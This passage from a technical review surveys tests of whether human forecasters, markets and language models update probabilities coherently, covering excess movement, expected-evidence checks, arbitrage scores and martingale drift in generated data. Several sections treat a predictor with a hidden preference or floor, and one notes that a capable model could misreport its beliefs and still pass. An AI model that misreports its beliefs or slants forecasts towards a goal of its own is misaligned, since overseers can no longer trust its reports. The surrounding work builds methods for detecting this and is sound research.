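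| Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

Movement in the volunteers' forecasts exceeded the reduction in their uncertainty by 20 per cent. This seems to be a stable habit, since forecasters with high excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have it in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average.

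Random error can also produce excess movement. If each report equals the forecaster's credence plus independent noise with variance σ², every revision adds 2σ² to the expected excess. Noise could explain the volunteers' result only if its standard deviation were about 0.13 when the credence is 0.5, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. They add that the test should count random fluctuations in a person's actual opinion as a fault. A similar correction for noise matters for language models, because their answers vary from one run to the next.

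The baseball model's estimates moved about 7 per cent too little. The model estimates a team's chance of winning from how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years, so it can be wrong if the game has changed. It can also lose information from earlier in the game. Suppose a team always wins after leading 2–0 but wins only 75 per cent of all games in which it leads 2–1. A model that uses only the current score will lower its estimate from 100 to 75 per cent when the other team scores, even though the team that led 2–0 is still certain to win. Such a model can violate the martingale property even if it is well calibrated and isn't biased towards either team.

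Betfair prices came close to passing, and the ratio fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades. However, prices overreacted early in games and underreacted later, and these errors nearly cancelled in the average. Treating a price as a belief is also an extra assumption, since each price comes from many traders with different opinions and budgets.

### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

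*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation for this pattern. It reports an experiment in which 500 people judged which of two equally likely possibilities was true after seeing one clue. The clue pointed to the truth with a stated probability, so a Bayesian would report that probability. The clues had 16 different strengths, some much weaker than usual. None of the 21 papers with similar experiments in a survey of earlier work had used a clue that was right less than 60 per cent of the time.

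People underreacted to clues that were right at least two thirds of the time, as earlier experiments had found. They overreacted to clues that were right less than 60 per cent of the time, and treated the weakest as though they were twice as strong as they were. The switch came at about 64 per cent. The researchers fitted the curve

$$\hat{S} = 0.88\,S^{0.76},$$

where S is the strength of the clue, measured by the logarithm of its odds of being right, and Ŝ is the strength people perceive. On this curve, a clue that is right 55 per cent of the time produces a credence of about 0.56, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time produces a credence of only 0.83.

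They attribute the curve to imprecise perception. When people are unsure of a clue's strength, they treat it as closer to average than it is. In line with this, participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, and errors shrank with experience.

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how strong each piece of news is. Augenblick and colleagues therefore used the time left before an event as a rough guide to strength, since today's news usually helps little in predicting share prices in three months but a lot in predicting tomorrow's. They studied more than 5 million bets on over 20,000 sporting events, and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. In both markets, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction when the outcome was far off, and the gap closed or reversed near the end, which for the options was the last two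 weeks. Option prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so the laboratory evidence is easier to interpret.

People's confidence in their initial estimate also affects how much they update. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025), participants estimated the proportion of white squares in a grid, then received a clue about the colour of one square. When they had up to 30 seconds to study the grid, they were more confident of the proportion and adjusted less to the clue than when they saw it for a quarter of a second. A Bayesian's response to the clue would depend only on the average estimate of the proportion.

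Overreaction can be far more costly than underreaction. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) consider an adversary who cannot see the evidence and can offer bets only after it arrives. Suppose a drug predictor overreacts to a good trial and reports a 0.85 chance of approval instead of the correct 0.7. It would pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on approval, losing an average of 10 cents per ticket, and the adversary could raise the stakes without limit.

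A predictor that underreacts might report 0.55 after a good trial and 0.35 after a bad one. If the adversary offers the ticket at 33 cents, the predictor buys it after either result. It loses 3 cents on average after a bad trial but gains 37 cents on average after a good one, so it comes out ahead overall. They prove that no offer of this kind can make a predictor that consistently underreacts lose on average.

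### When one revision predicts the next

An older test looks at the order of revisions. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus considered repeated forecasts of the same event, such as a given year's economic growth. If the forecaster uses all the available information, past revisions should not help to predict the next one. A tester can therefore estimate b in the regression

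$$p_{t+1} - p_t = a + b\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) + \text{error},$$

where the martingale property implies that b is zero. Nordhaus found that revisions tended to continue in the same direction, a sign that forecasters adjusted too slowly.

Suppose a bad trial should immediately move the approval forecast from 0.4 to 0.3, and a good one should move it to 0.7. A slow predictor makes half the move today and the rest tomorrow, so its second revision equals its first and b is 1. For a predictor that moves 50 per cent too far and then corrects itself, going from 0.4 to 0.25 to 0.3 or from 0.4 to 0.85 to 0.7, b is −1/3.

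Slow adjustment can be harder to detect with excess movement than with Nordhaus's test. If one forecast goes from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8 and another from 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.6, each first revision predicts the second perfectly, but the second revisions have excess movement of −0.04 and +0.04, which cancel. However, Nordhaus's test requires the tester to decide how soon to look for the next revision. Comparing revisions on consecutive days would probably miss a swing that took a month to reverse, while excess movement does not depend on the timing.

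Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests by simulating forecasters who receive a series of clues, each right 75 per cent of the time. Some forecasters overweighted or underweighted new evidence, or their prior beliefs, by 5 to 20 per cent. The table shows how often each test detected the fault in a sample of 100 belief streams. A forecaster without faults would fail a test about 5 per cent of the time.

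| Fault | Excess movement | Correlated revisions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on new evidence | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Too little weight on new evidence | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Too little weight on earlier beliefs | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Too much weight on earlier beliefs | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starting at 0.6 when 0.5 is correct | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The last row is the closest to a predictor that favours one answer, and the simplest test does best there. Excess movement is a poor way to detect such a preference. If a predictor's forecasts rise by an average of 0.05 regardless of the news, the excess is +0.02 for a forecast that starts at 0.3 and −0.02 for one that starts at 0.7, so the excesses cancel out in a set of questions split evenly between those starting points. The excess is also zero for every forecast that starts at exactly 0.5, wherever it moves next.

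Testing the average change would reveal this drift only if the tester knew which answer the predictor favoured. If half the questions asked about approval and half about refusal, the rises and falls would cancel unless the tester first converted every forecast to a probability of approval.

For a predictor that steers towards a particular probability, Augenblick and Rabin suggest replacing 0.5 in their test with the suspected target $p^*$ and averaging

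$$(p_t - p^*)(p_t - p_{t+1}).$$

With a target of 0.9, the predictor whose forecasts rise by 0.05 would score +0.03 from a forecast of 0.3 and +0.01 from 0.7, so the scores don't cancel. The tester still has to guess the target, and should choose it before looking at the data, because trying many targets would produce some positive results by chance.

Nordhaus's regression also works on forecasts of quantities, such as inflation, but there is no natural limit on how far such forecasts should move. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of them could be highly probable for some Bayesian. For instance, a forecast could rationally bounce between two values for years if each bounce reflected the absence of an extremely rare but enormous shock. To test these forecasts for excess movement, a tester also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was about the quantity.

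### What an unseen expectation can excuse

The same difficulty affects probabilities when the observer does not know what evidence the predictor expected. An honest predictor might expect a quarter of drug trials to succeed when half do. If its forecast moves by 0.3 after a success and 0.1 after a failure, its average squared movement is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.05, while its uncertainty falls by only 0.03. Its movement is 67 per cent larger than its fall in uncertainty, even though it updates correctly on every trial.

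In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) works out how far this excuse extends. In the model, an observer sees the credences of many identical predictors without error, both before and after the evidence arrives. Only the predictors' expectations about the evidence are hidden. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, the observer can reject Bayesian updating only when the predictors on average give some probability to an outcome they had previously ruled out.

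Even the predictor with a floor of 0.6, whose report rises from 0.4 to an average of 0.625, passes this test. As in the earlier example of a credence that always rises, an observer could suppose that the predictor expected a result that never arrives. If it had given probability 0.36 to the discovery of a fatal side effect, which would have ruled out approval, its expected later credence would have been

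$$0.64 \times 0.625 + 0.36 \times 0 = 0.4.$$

Molavi's general condition in *Misspecified Bayesianism* is that the current credences must be a mixture of the average later credences and some other distribution. Here, that other distribution is certainty of refusal.

The observer can reject more by assuming more about what the predictor expects. The table applies three assumptions to the predictor with the floor and to the one-sided predictor, which reports 0.7 after a good trial and 0.35 after a bad one.

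| What the observer assumes | What Bayesian updating then requires | Floor | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor knows how often each result occurs | Later credences average to the current one | Fails | Fails |
| It expects only the results that do occur, perhaps with the wrong probabilities | The current credence lies between the lowest and highest later ones | Fails | Passes |
| Nothing about its expectations | It never gives probability to something it had ruled out | Passes | Passes |

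A long record makes some excuses for a predictor's forecasts implausible, such as that it rightly feared disasters that happened not to occur. If 50 unrelated drugs each had the 0.36 chance of disaster that the predictor gave them, the probability of seeing no disasters would be less than one in a billion. Molavi's observer sees each predictor update only once, before the predictor could learn that its fear was misplaced.

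### Error or motive

Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test shows whether forecasts violate Bayesian updating but not how the violation arose. The volunteers' 20 per cent excess movement could come from overweighting each news story, forgetting older ones, or wanting to look decisive. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so exaggerating a forecast did not reduce their pay. A stable personal habit would fit any of these explanations.

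Consistent drift towards one answer would be more suggestive, but it could come from either one-sided reading or a stake in the outcome. A tester cannot vary the incentives in a historical record, which usually contains only the answer each person gave under the incentives they had.

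## Asking language models for the conditional forecasts in advance

A historical record contains only the forecasts that people chose to give, but a tester can ask a language model for others. In the drug example, the tester could ask for the probability of approval, the probability of a good trial, and the probability of approval given each trial result, all before the result is known. If the tester asks each question in a separate conversation, the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another, as a person who remembered the earlier questions might. By the law of total probability, the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the model's probability for each trial result, should equal its current forecast of approval. The model learns nothing during this test, so any gap means its current answers are inconsistent.

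### Building the questions

Paleka and colleagues call this the expected-evidence check and include it among ten tests of whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. They took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had language models write others from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the tested models' training data ended.

Each test needs two related questions, P and Q. A language model rated 2,000 possible pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the best. GPT-4o then wrote the two conditional questions, P given Q and P given not-Q, and another model call filtered out any set of questions whose wording did not match the intended logic. In one set, P is whether the space industry will earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Q is whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in the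 2026 midterm elections. The tested model answers all four questions separately. Most models answered 500 sets of questions for each of the ten checks.

In this example, Q is answered before P, as the trial result arrives before the regulator's decision. The law of total probability holds in either order, but the conditional forecasts can represent later credences only if Q is answered first.

### From a gap to a score

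The predictor that exaggerates today's approval forecast to 0.6 answers the other three questions honestly. It gives 0.25 for a good trial, 0.7 for approval after a good result, and 0.3 for approval after a bad one. These answers imply an approval forecast of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the gap is 0.2. Paleka and colleagues score such gaps in two ways.

Their arbitrage metric treats the four answers as opening prices in four betting markets. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) dollars if the claim is true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. A conditional market pays nothing if its condition fails. The metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Each trade moves the price, so this profit is finite and grows with the size of the contradiction. If the prices stayed fixed, any contradiction would allow unlimited profit.

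For the exaggerating predictor, the trader's best prices are these:

| Market | Predictor's price | Trader's price |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Good trial | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Approval, given a good trial | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Approval, given a bad trial | 0.30 | 0.39 |

If the trial succeeds and the regulator approves the drug, the trader loses 18.2 cents in the first market and gains 11.8 and 10.5 cents in the next two, a profit of 4.1 cents. The other three outcomes give the same profit. Paleka and colleagues calculate the metric numerically for this check, but it depends only on the stated probability p and the probability m that the other three answers imply:

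$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{pm} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-m)}\right).$$

They count a violation when V is at least 0.01, roughly the score of a model that gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. These should sum to 1, and the same error of 0.1 scores higher near certainty. For example, probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9 and score about 0.057.

The frequentist metric compares the gap with the random error of an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. If q is the stated probability of a good trial, and $c_G$ and $c_B$ are the stated probabilities of approval given a good and a bad one, the metric is

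$$v = \frac{|p - m|}{\sqrt{S + 0.001}}, \qquad S = p(1-p) + q^2c_G(1-c_G) + (1-q)^2c_B(1-c_B) + q(1-q)(c_G-c_B)^2.$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. For the exaggerating predictor, v is 0.2/0.634, or 0.315. If the imaginary forecaster ran 400 simulations for each question, a gap this large would be 6.3 standard deviations from zero. Paleka and colleagues count a gap above 2.58 standard deviations as a violation, which corresponds to a v of 0.129.

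A predictor with a small distortion can pass at these thresholds. Suppose a one-sided predictor gives approval a probability of 0.4 today and openly forecasts that it will report 0.7 after a good trial and 0.35 after a bad one. Its gap is 0.0375, and it passes both tests, scoring 0.001 on the arbitrage metric and 0.06 on the frequentist metric. A predictor that openly forecasts a floor of 0.6 for its later reports has a gap of 0.225 and fails both.

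### What the models answered

The best-known results are for older models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the expected-evidence check on 45 to 47 per cent of question sets by the arbitrage metric and 63 to 69 per cent by the frequentist metric. Its average frequentist score was about 0.27. In the drug example, a model would get that score by giving approval a probability of 0.57 when its other answers implied 0.4.

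The check needs no outcomes, so Paleka and colleagues could also ask GPT-4o about events as far off as 2028 and score its answers immediately. Chandak, Goel and colleagues later used the same long-range questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model released in April 2025, on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, and called the result OpenForecaster-8B.

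| Model | Questions | Average arbitrage score | Average frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Forecasting sites | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| o1-mini | News articles | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Events up to 2028 | 0.031 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | Events up to 2028 | 0.041 | 0.240 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | Events up to 2028 | 0.034 | 0.195 |

The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, not consistency, yet violations of the expected-evidence check fell by 18 or 19 per cent. However, the trained model was worse at making the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, with violations rising by 46 per cent on the arbitrage metric. Across all ten checks, the detailed results of Chandak and colleagues show violations falling by 15 per cent on one metric and 4 per cent on the other, although their main text gives 44 and 19 per cent. None of these models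 is close to the best models of late 2026.

Paleka and colleagues hoped that consistency could serve as a proxy for accuracy when outcomes are years away. They compared each model's average violation with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. For the expected-evidence check, the correlation was 0.77 or 0.20 on questions from forecasting sites, depending on the metric, and 0.06 or −0.11 on questions from news articles. Correlations were much stronger, from 0.69 to 0.92, for a check that the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both. The comparison covered only a small group of models, and some of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

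The expected-evidence check may track accuracy poorly because a model can easily pass it while ignoring Q. A model that gives P the same probability whether or not Q happens will have no gap, whatever probability it gives Q. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question passes this way, but it fails the multiplication check because it gives P and Q both happening a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A tester can make the expected-evidence check harder to pass this way by choosing a Q that clearly matters, such as a decisive trial, and requiring the two conditional forecasts to differ.

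### Contradiction or noise

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and this alone can produce violations. Suppose each of the four answers about the drug contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if the underlying beliefs were coherent, the answers would exceed the frequentist threshold more than a fifth of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they would exceed it more than half the time.

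The results for o1-mini suggest that this matters in practice. When Paleka and colleagues asked it the same question in different words, its two answers differed by more than the frequentist threshold in 56 to 61 per cent of cases, not far below its failure rate on the expected-evidence check. By the arbitrage metric, it failed the rewording test more often than the expected-evidence check. Many of its failures on the expected-evidence check may therefore have been unrelated to how it reasons about evidence. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers would average out the random error, but not any consistent effect of wording.

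Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' inconsistency with a more demanding baseline. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. They withheld one attribute of each patient and asked for the probability of disease, the probability of each possible value of the attribute, and the probability of disease given each value. The probabilities of disease given each value, weighted by the probabilities of those values, should average to the first answer.

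For comparison, they trained two statistical models, one to estimate the risk of disease without the attribute and the other to estimate it with the attribute. Nothing forced these two models to agree, so the gap between them indicates how much inconsistency comes from making the estimates separately. The language models' gaps were typically much larger, and none of the four language models was consistently best.

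Yamin and colleagues also asked the models, in separate conversations, to diagnose the patient or decline to. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried some information about the disease that the stated probability did not. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of only 5 or 6 per cent for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama. This comparison could help detect a model that states one set of probabilities and acts on another, although Yamin and colleagues warn that a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. Doing well on the comparison did not guarantee coherent probabilities, so a tester would also need to check for coherence.

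### Comparing the size of each update

The expected-evidence check tests only an average, in which errors can cancel. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that compares updates one at a time. It measured the probability a model assigned to particular words as the continuation of a text, rather than asking the model to state probabilities.

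One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite author. They measured the probabilities the model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for "social observers". They also measured how probable the model considered that preference if the speaker had already named each author. A separate instance of the model supplied each number. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem requires

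$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}.$$

The left side is the update the model made, and the right side is the update that its own probabilities for the evidence imply. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the two, computed here over 6,460 comparisons. Larger models generally had higher coefficients. The coefficient rose from 0.66 for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for the one with 8 billion, and from 0.67 for the Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion to 0.74 for the one with 15 billion.

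A high correlation does not mean that the updates are the right size, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore measured the slope, which should also be 1. It was below 1 for every model and only 0.46 for the larger Llama. If the drug predictor changed its log odds by 46 per cent of the right amount, it would report 0.54 after a good trial and 0.35 after a bad one. Weighted by the probability of each result, those reports average to 0.40, so the predictor would pass the expected-evidence check despite being wrong in both cases.

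The low slopes might partly reflect the method. They were lower when the evidence was worded in a way to which the model assigned a low probability, and a phrase's probability is an uncertain measure of a model's beliefs. Imran and colleagues also tested only models with at most 15 billion parameters and without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. An earlier study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's measure, based on the size of errors, may have penalised GPT-4 for making more confident predictions.

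### What a perfect score would establish

Andrews proposes a measure of incoherence that applies to any collection of events, instead of one equation at a time. A bettor may stake up to one dollar in total, for or against any of the events, at the model's stated probabilities. The sure-loss measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

$$L = \max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\left(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i\right), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1,$$

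where $b_i$ is the stake on event i, $p_i$ is the model's probability for it, and $\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise.

Andrews states the measure for unconditional events, so a tester would ask for the probabilities of combinations of events. Suppose the exaggerating predictor gives 0.6 for approval, 0.175 for a good trial result followed by approval, and 0.225 for a bad result followed by approval. A bettor can buy three bets at these odds, one against approval and one on each combination, each paying a third of a dollar if it wins. The bettor then makes 6.7 cents whatever happens. More simply, the measure is the smallest amount that would make the answers coherent if each could move by up to that much. Here, lowering the first answer by 0.067 and raising each of the others by 0.067 makes the first equal the sum of the other two.

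A score of zero means only that some probability distribution fits all the answers, even if that distribution is inaccurate. For example, a model that assigned 100% probability to every drug winning approval and every trial succeeding could score zero.

The score also covers only the questions the tester asked. Andrews suggests having a second model look for questions that expose contradictions, and asking each question in several wordings. The tester should keep the model in the same role throughout, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether a model's answers in different roles should agree.

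### Repairing the answers

A trader who exploits a contradiction ends up with consistent prices, which could serve as improved forecasts. In the drug example, the trader would change the probability of approval from 0.6 to 0.5. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. After they corrected each forecast against four different Qs, the model's average violation of the expected-evidence check fell from 0.015 to 0.007, and its Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.173. But repeatedly correcting its forecasts so that the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to 1 worsened its Brier score to 0.201 and doubled its violations of the multiplication check. They concluded that making forecasts more consistent in one respect did not reliably make them more accurate.

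Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They began with GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and generated questions related to each original one. Some were about the opposite outcome, some divided the possibilities into exclusive cases, and others formed chains in which each event implied the next. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasoning in a group and revise the probabilities together.

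On questions published between May and July 2026, this method improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and reduced violations by 82 to 90 per cent. Without the written reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7 per cent. Simply moving the original forecasts to the nearest consistent set eliminated the violations but improved accuracy by only 2.8 per cent. The method did not cover conditional forecasts, so the results do not show how GPT-5.1 would do on the expected-evidence check.

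GPT-5.1, a much newer model than o1-mini, was still inconsistent in its unrevised forecasts. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite had a mean squared error of 0.047, which corresponds to missing a total of 1 by about 0.2. Some of this was noise, but probably not all. If the errors had been independent from run to run, averaging ten runs should have cut the squared error by 90 per cent. When Yuan and colleagues tried this, violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive cases must add up to 1 fell by only 42 per cent.

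Repairing contradictory forecasts makes hidden goals harder to detect. The trader's 0.5 lies halfway between the exaggerated forecast and the honest one, and the four answers give no way to tell which is which. The repair removes the contradiction but leaves half the exaggeration. A tester therefore needs the answers from before any such system revised them.

### Looking for a preference in the gaps

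Neither the arbitrage metric nor the frequentist metric accounts for the direction of a gap, which a tester needs to know to tell whether a predictor favours approval. The tester could instead average the signed gaps. The one-sided predictor that passed both thresholds has a gap of 0.0375 in the same direction on every drug. If noise gave the gaps a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 300 unrelated drugs would have a standard error of about 0.012, so a gap of 0.0375 would be more than three standard errors from zero.

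A consistent direction could still be an ordinary error. A model might overestimate the probability of whatever a conditional question describes, perhaps because the question makes it easier to imagine. Asking about refusal as well would help detect this, because a model with this habit would also overestimate the probability of refusal.

If a predictor states honest conditional forecasts and hides its floor, averaging those forecasts will not reveal the floor. The floor affects only what the predictor reports after a bad trial, and this kind of test ends before that report.

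## Letting a model generate its own future evidence

To find a hidden floor, a tester has to see what the predictor reports after a bad trial. The tester can wait for real trials to finish, or have a language model make up a trial result, read it as though it were real, and give a new probability of approval. The tester repeats the second method many times from the same starting point. If the model writes each result as often as it expects that result to occur, the plain average of the new probabilities is the model's expected later report.

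For the drug predictor with a floor of 0.6, that average would be 0.625 instead of 0.4, even if the predictor had stated honest conditional forecasts in advance. The main experiments use simpler evidence, such as coin flips and repeated answers to one question.

### Imagining more coin flips

Data are exchangeable when every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. For example, two heads followed by a tail should be as probable as a tail followed by two heads, because the order of the flips gives no information about the coin.

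Suppose a Bayesian begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally probable. After h heads in n flips, its probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so after two heads and a tail it is 0.6. The Bayesian now imagines two more flips, using its own probabilities:

| Imagined flips | Probability | New prediction of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.4 | 5/7 |
| One of each | 0.4 | 4/7 |
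| Two tails | 0.2 | 3/7 |

The new predictions average 0.6 again. The same happens with any number of imagined flips. Let m be the current prediction, (h + 1)/(n + 2). Since the flips are exchangeable, each imagined flip has the same probability m of being heads, and the Bayesian expects km heads in k flips. Its expected later prediction is therefore

$$\frac{h+1+km}{n+2+k} = \frac{m(n+2)+km}{n+2+k} = m.$$

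This argument needs only the fact that all the future flips have the same probability of heads, given the data so far. Predictions with this feature are conditionally identically distributed:

$$P(x_{n+k}=x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_{n+1}=x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1.$$

*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) explains that this condition is weaker than exchangeability and equivalent to the martingale property for the predictions. A predictor can meet it and still assign different probabilities to the same flips in a different order. For instance, suppose a predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads, moves halfway towards the first flip, and then moves only a tenth of the way towards the second. It gives two heads and then a tail a probability of 0.084, but a tail and then two heads only 0.041. Its predictions still have no drift.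 If it currently predicts heads with probability p and moves a fraction w of the way towards the next flip, its prediction rises by w(1 − p) with probability p and falls by wp with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is zero for any w. Averaging over simulated flips therefore cannot show whether a predictor overreacts to them.

The tester also has to compare predictions made for different future steps. Checking that a model's samples match its predictions at each step would show nothing, because a language model draws each token, or piece of text, from its own probabilities. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* that the resulting errors average zero. A model that predicted heads with probability 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8, regardless of the results, would pass that check at every step even though its predictions drifted by 0.2.

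The sampling settings can also create drift. Many systems sample at a low "temperature", which makes likely answers more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 would generate heads 69 per cent of the time. If it then updated like the Bayesian above, its next prediction would average 0.615.

### Uncertainty as missing data

Fong and colleagues use imagined data to measure uncertainty, not to test predictors. They start from the idea that anyone who had seen every flip of a coin would know its bias, so uncertainty about the bias comes from the flips nobody has seen. Their procedure, predictive resampling, fills in the missing flips:

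1. Draw the next observation from the current prediction.
2. Add it to the data, update the prediction, and draw again until the prediction barely moves.
3. Record where the prediction settled, go back to the original data and repeat.

The recorded values form the martingale posterior. If the predictions come from an ordinary Bayesian model, it matches the usual posterior distribution. In one demonstration, ten observations gave an estimated mean of 1.84. The final estimates from many runs, each with 1,000 imagined observations, were spread around 1.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.30, almost exactly as Bayes' rule implies.

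In a simple version, the statistician puts the observed data in an urn as coloured balls, draws one at random, and returns it with another ball of the same colour. After many draws, the share of each colour settles, but at a different level on each run.

The procedure relies on the martingale property because probabilities that have it always converge, by a theorem of Doob's. The property also makes the final predictions average to the first one. The imagined data come entirely from the model, so they should show how uncertain the model is without changing its best estimate.

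Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give an example where a failure would matter. A drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the other 50, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift upward, the drug will seem more effective without any new data from patients. They call such drift "introspective hallucination".

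Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, prove that predictions can settle without the martingale property if the possible drift at each step shrinks so quickly that the total is finite. A model that drifted for five steps and then stopped would meet this condition, but its final predictions need not average to its first. If it drifted upward by 0.1 in total, its martingale posterior would be centred 0.1 above its original prediction.

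### Coins, random numbers and an invented disease

Falck and colleagues tested whether language models behave like Bayesians when they predict from examples in a prompt. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released by 2023. The first task used flips of a biased coin, and the second used numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. The third used patient records for an invented disease, which affected 70 per cent of people with a fever and 30 per cent of those without. The researchers told the models in the prompts that the observations were independent draws from one source.

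For the coins and numbers, each model saw 20, 50 or 100 observations and generated up to 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the data. The first test statistic compares the two halves of the continuations:

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left(z_i^{(j)} - z_{i+m/2}^{(j)}\right),$$

where $z_i^{(j)}$ is the i-th value in continuation j, J is the number of continuations and m is their length. If heads made up 50 per cent of the first halves and 55 per cent of the second, $T_1$ would be −0.05. The second statistic measures whether a value is more closely related to the next value than to one further on. It could expose a model that tended to repeat its last flip, even if the share of heads stayed constant. A model failed if either statistic fell outside the range that a Bayesian produced in 95 per cent of simulations.

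With coins, most models passed on short continuations (GPT-4 was the main exception), but failures became more common on long ones. When Llama 2 and Mistral saw 100 flips and generated 1,000 more, they kept drifting towards 1, the symbol for heads. With numbers whose true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed even on short continuations. But GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71, which is too low for any Bayesian who knew the true variance was 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

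Some drift is to be expected on long continuations, because a model's mistakes become part of its input. If the chance of an error were 1 per cent at each step, a model would make at least one error in 100 steps 63 per cent of the time. Falck and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the short continuations and removed outliers.

They also looked at how widely the continuations differed, which depends on how strongly a model updates. This spread can reveal overreaction that an average misses. As the number of observed flips grew, the spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips.

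### A hundred answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They told a model to write a long list of answers to one question, each drawn from its own probabilities for the options. At every line they read the model's exact probabilities for A, B, C and so on, instead of estimating them from samples. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on questions from CommonsenseQA, the harder part of AI2-ARC, and TinyMMLU.

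The average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers, then levelled off. The early shift violates the martingale property. Levelling off is necessary for the property but does not establish it, since the probabilities in individual lists could still change predictably, with the changes cancelling in the average. A larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B, showed the same pattern. In a preliminary experiment, its written solutions to mathematics and science problems also showed this pattern, becoming more alike on average as the list grew.

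Kim and colleagues could shorten the unstable period by seeding the list with answers the model had given when asked the question normally. The table shows how this affected Llama's accuracy and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0%, error 0.107 | 80.5%, error 0.125 | 61.2%, error 0.246 |
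| List without seeds | 50.0%, error 0.127 | 62.6%, error 0.162 | 46.0%, error 0.176 |
| List with five seeds | 78.0%, error 0.197 | 80.7%, error 0.126 | 61.2%, error 0.128 |
| Five seeds, after fine-tuning | 77.0%, error 0.067 | 80.5%, error 0.085 | 62.2%, error 0.157 |

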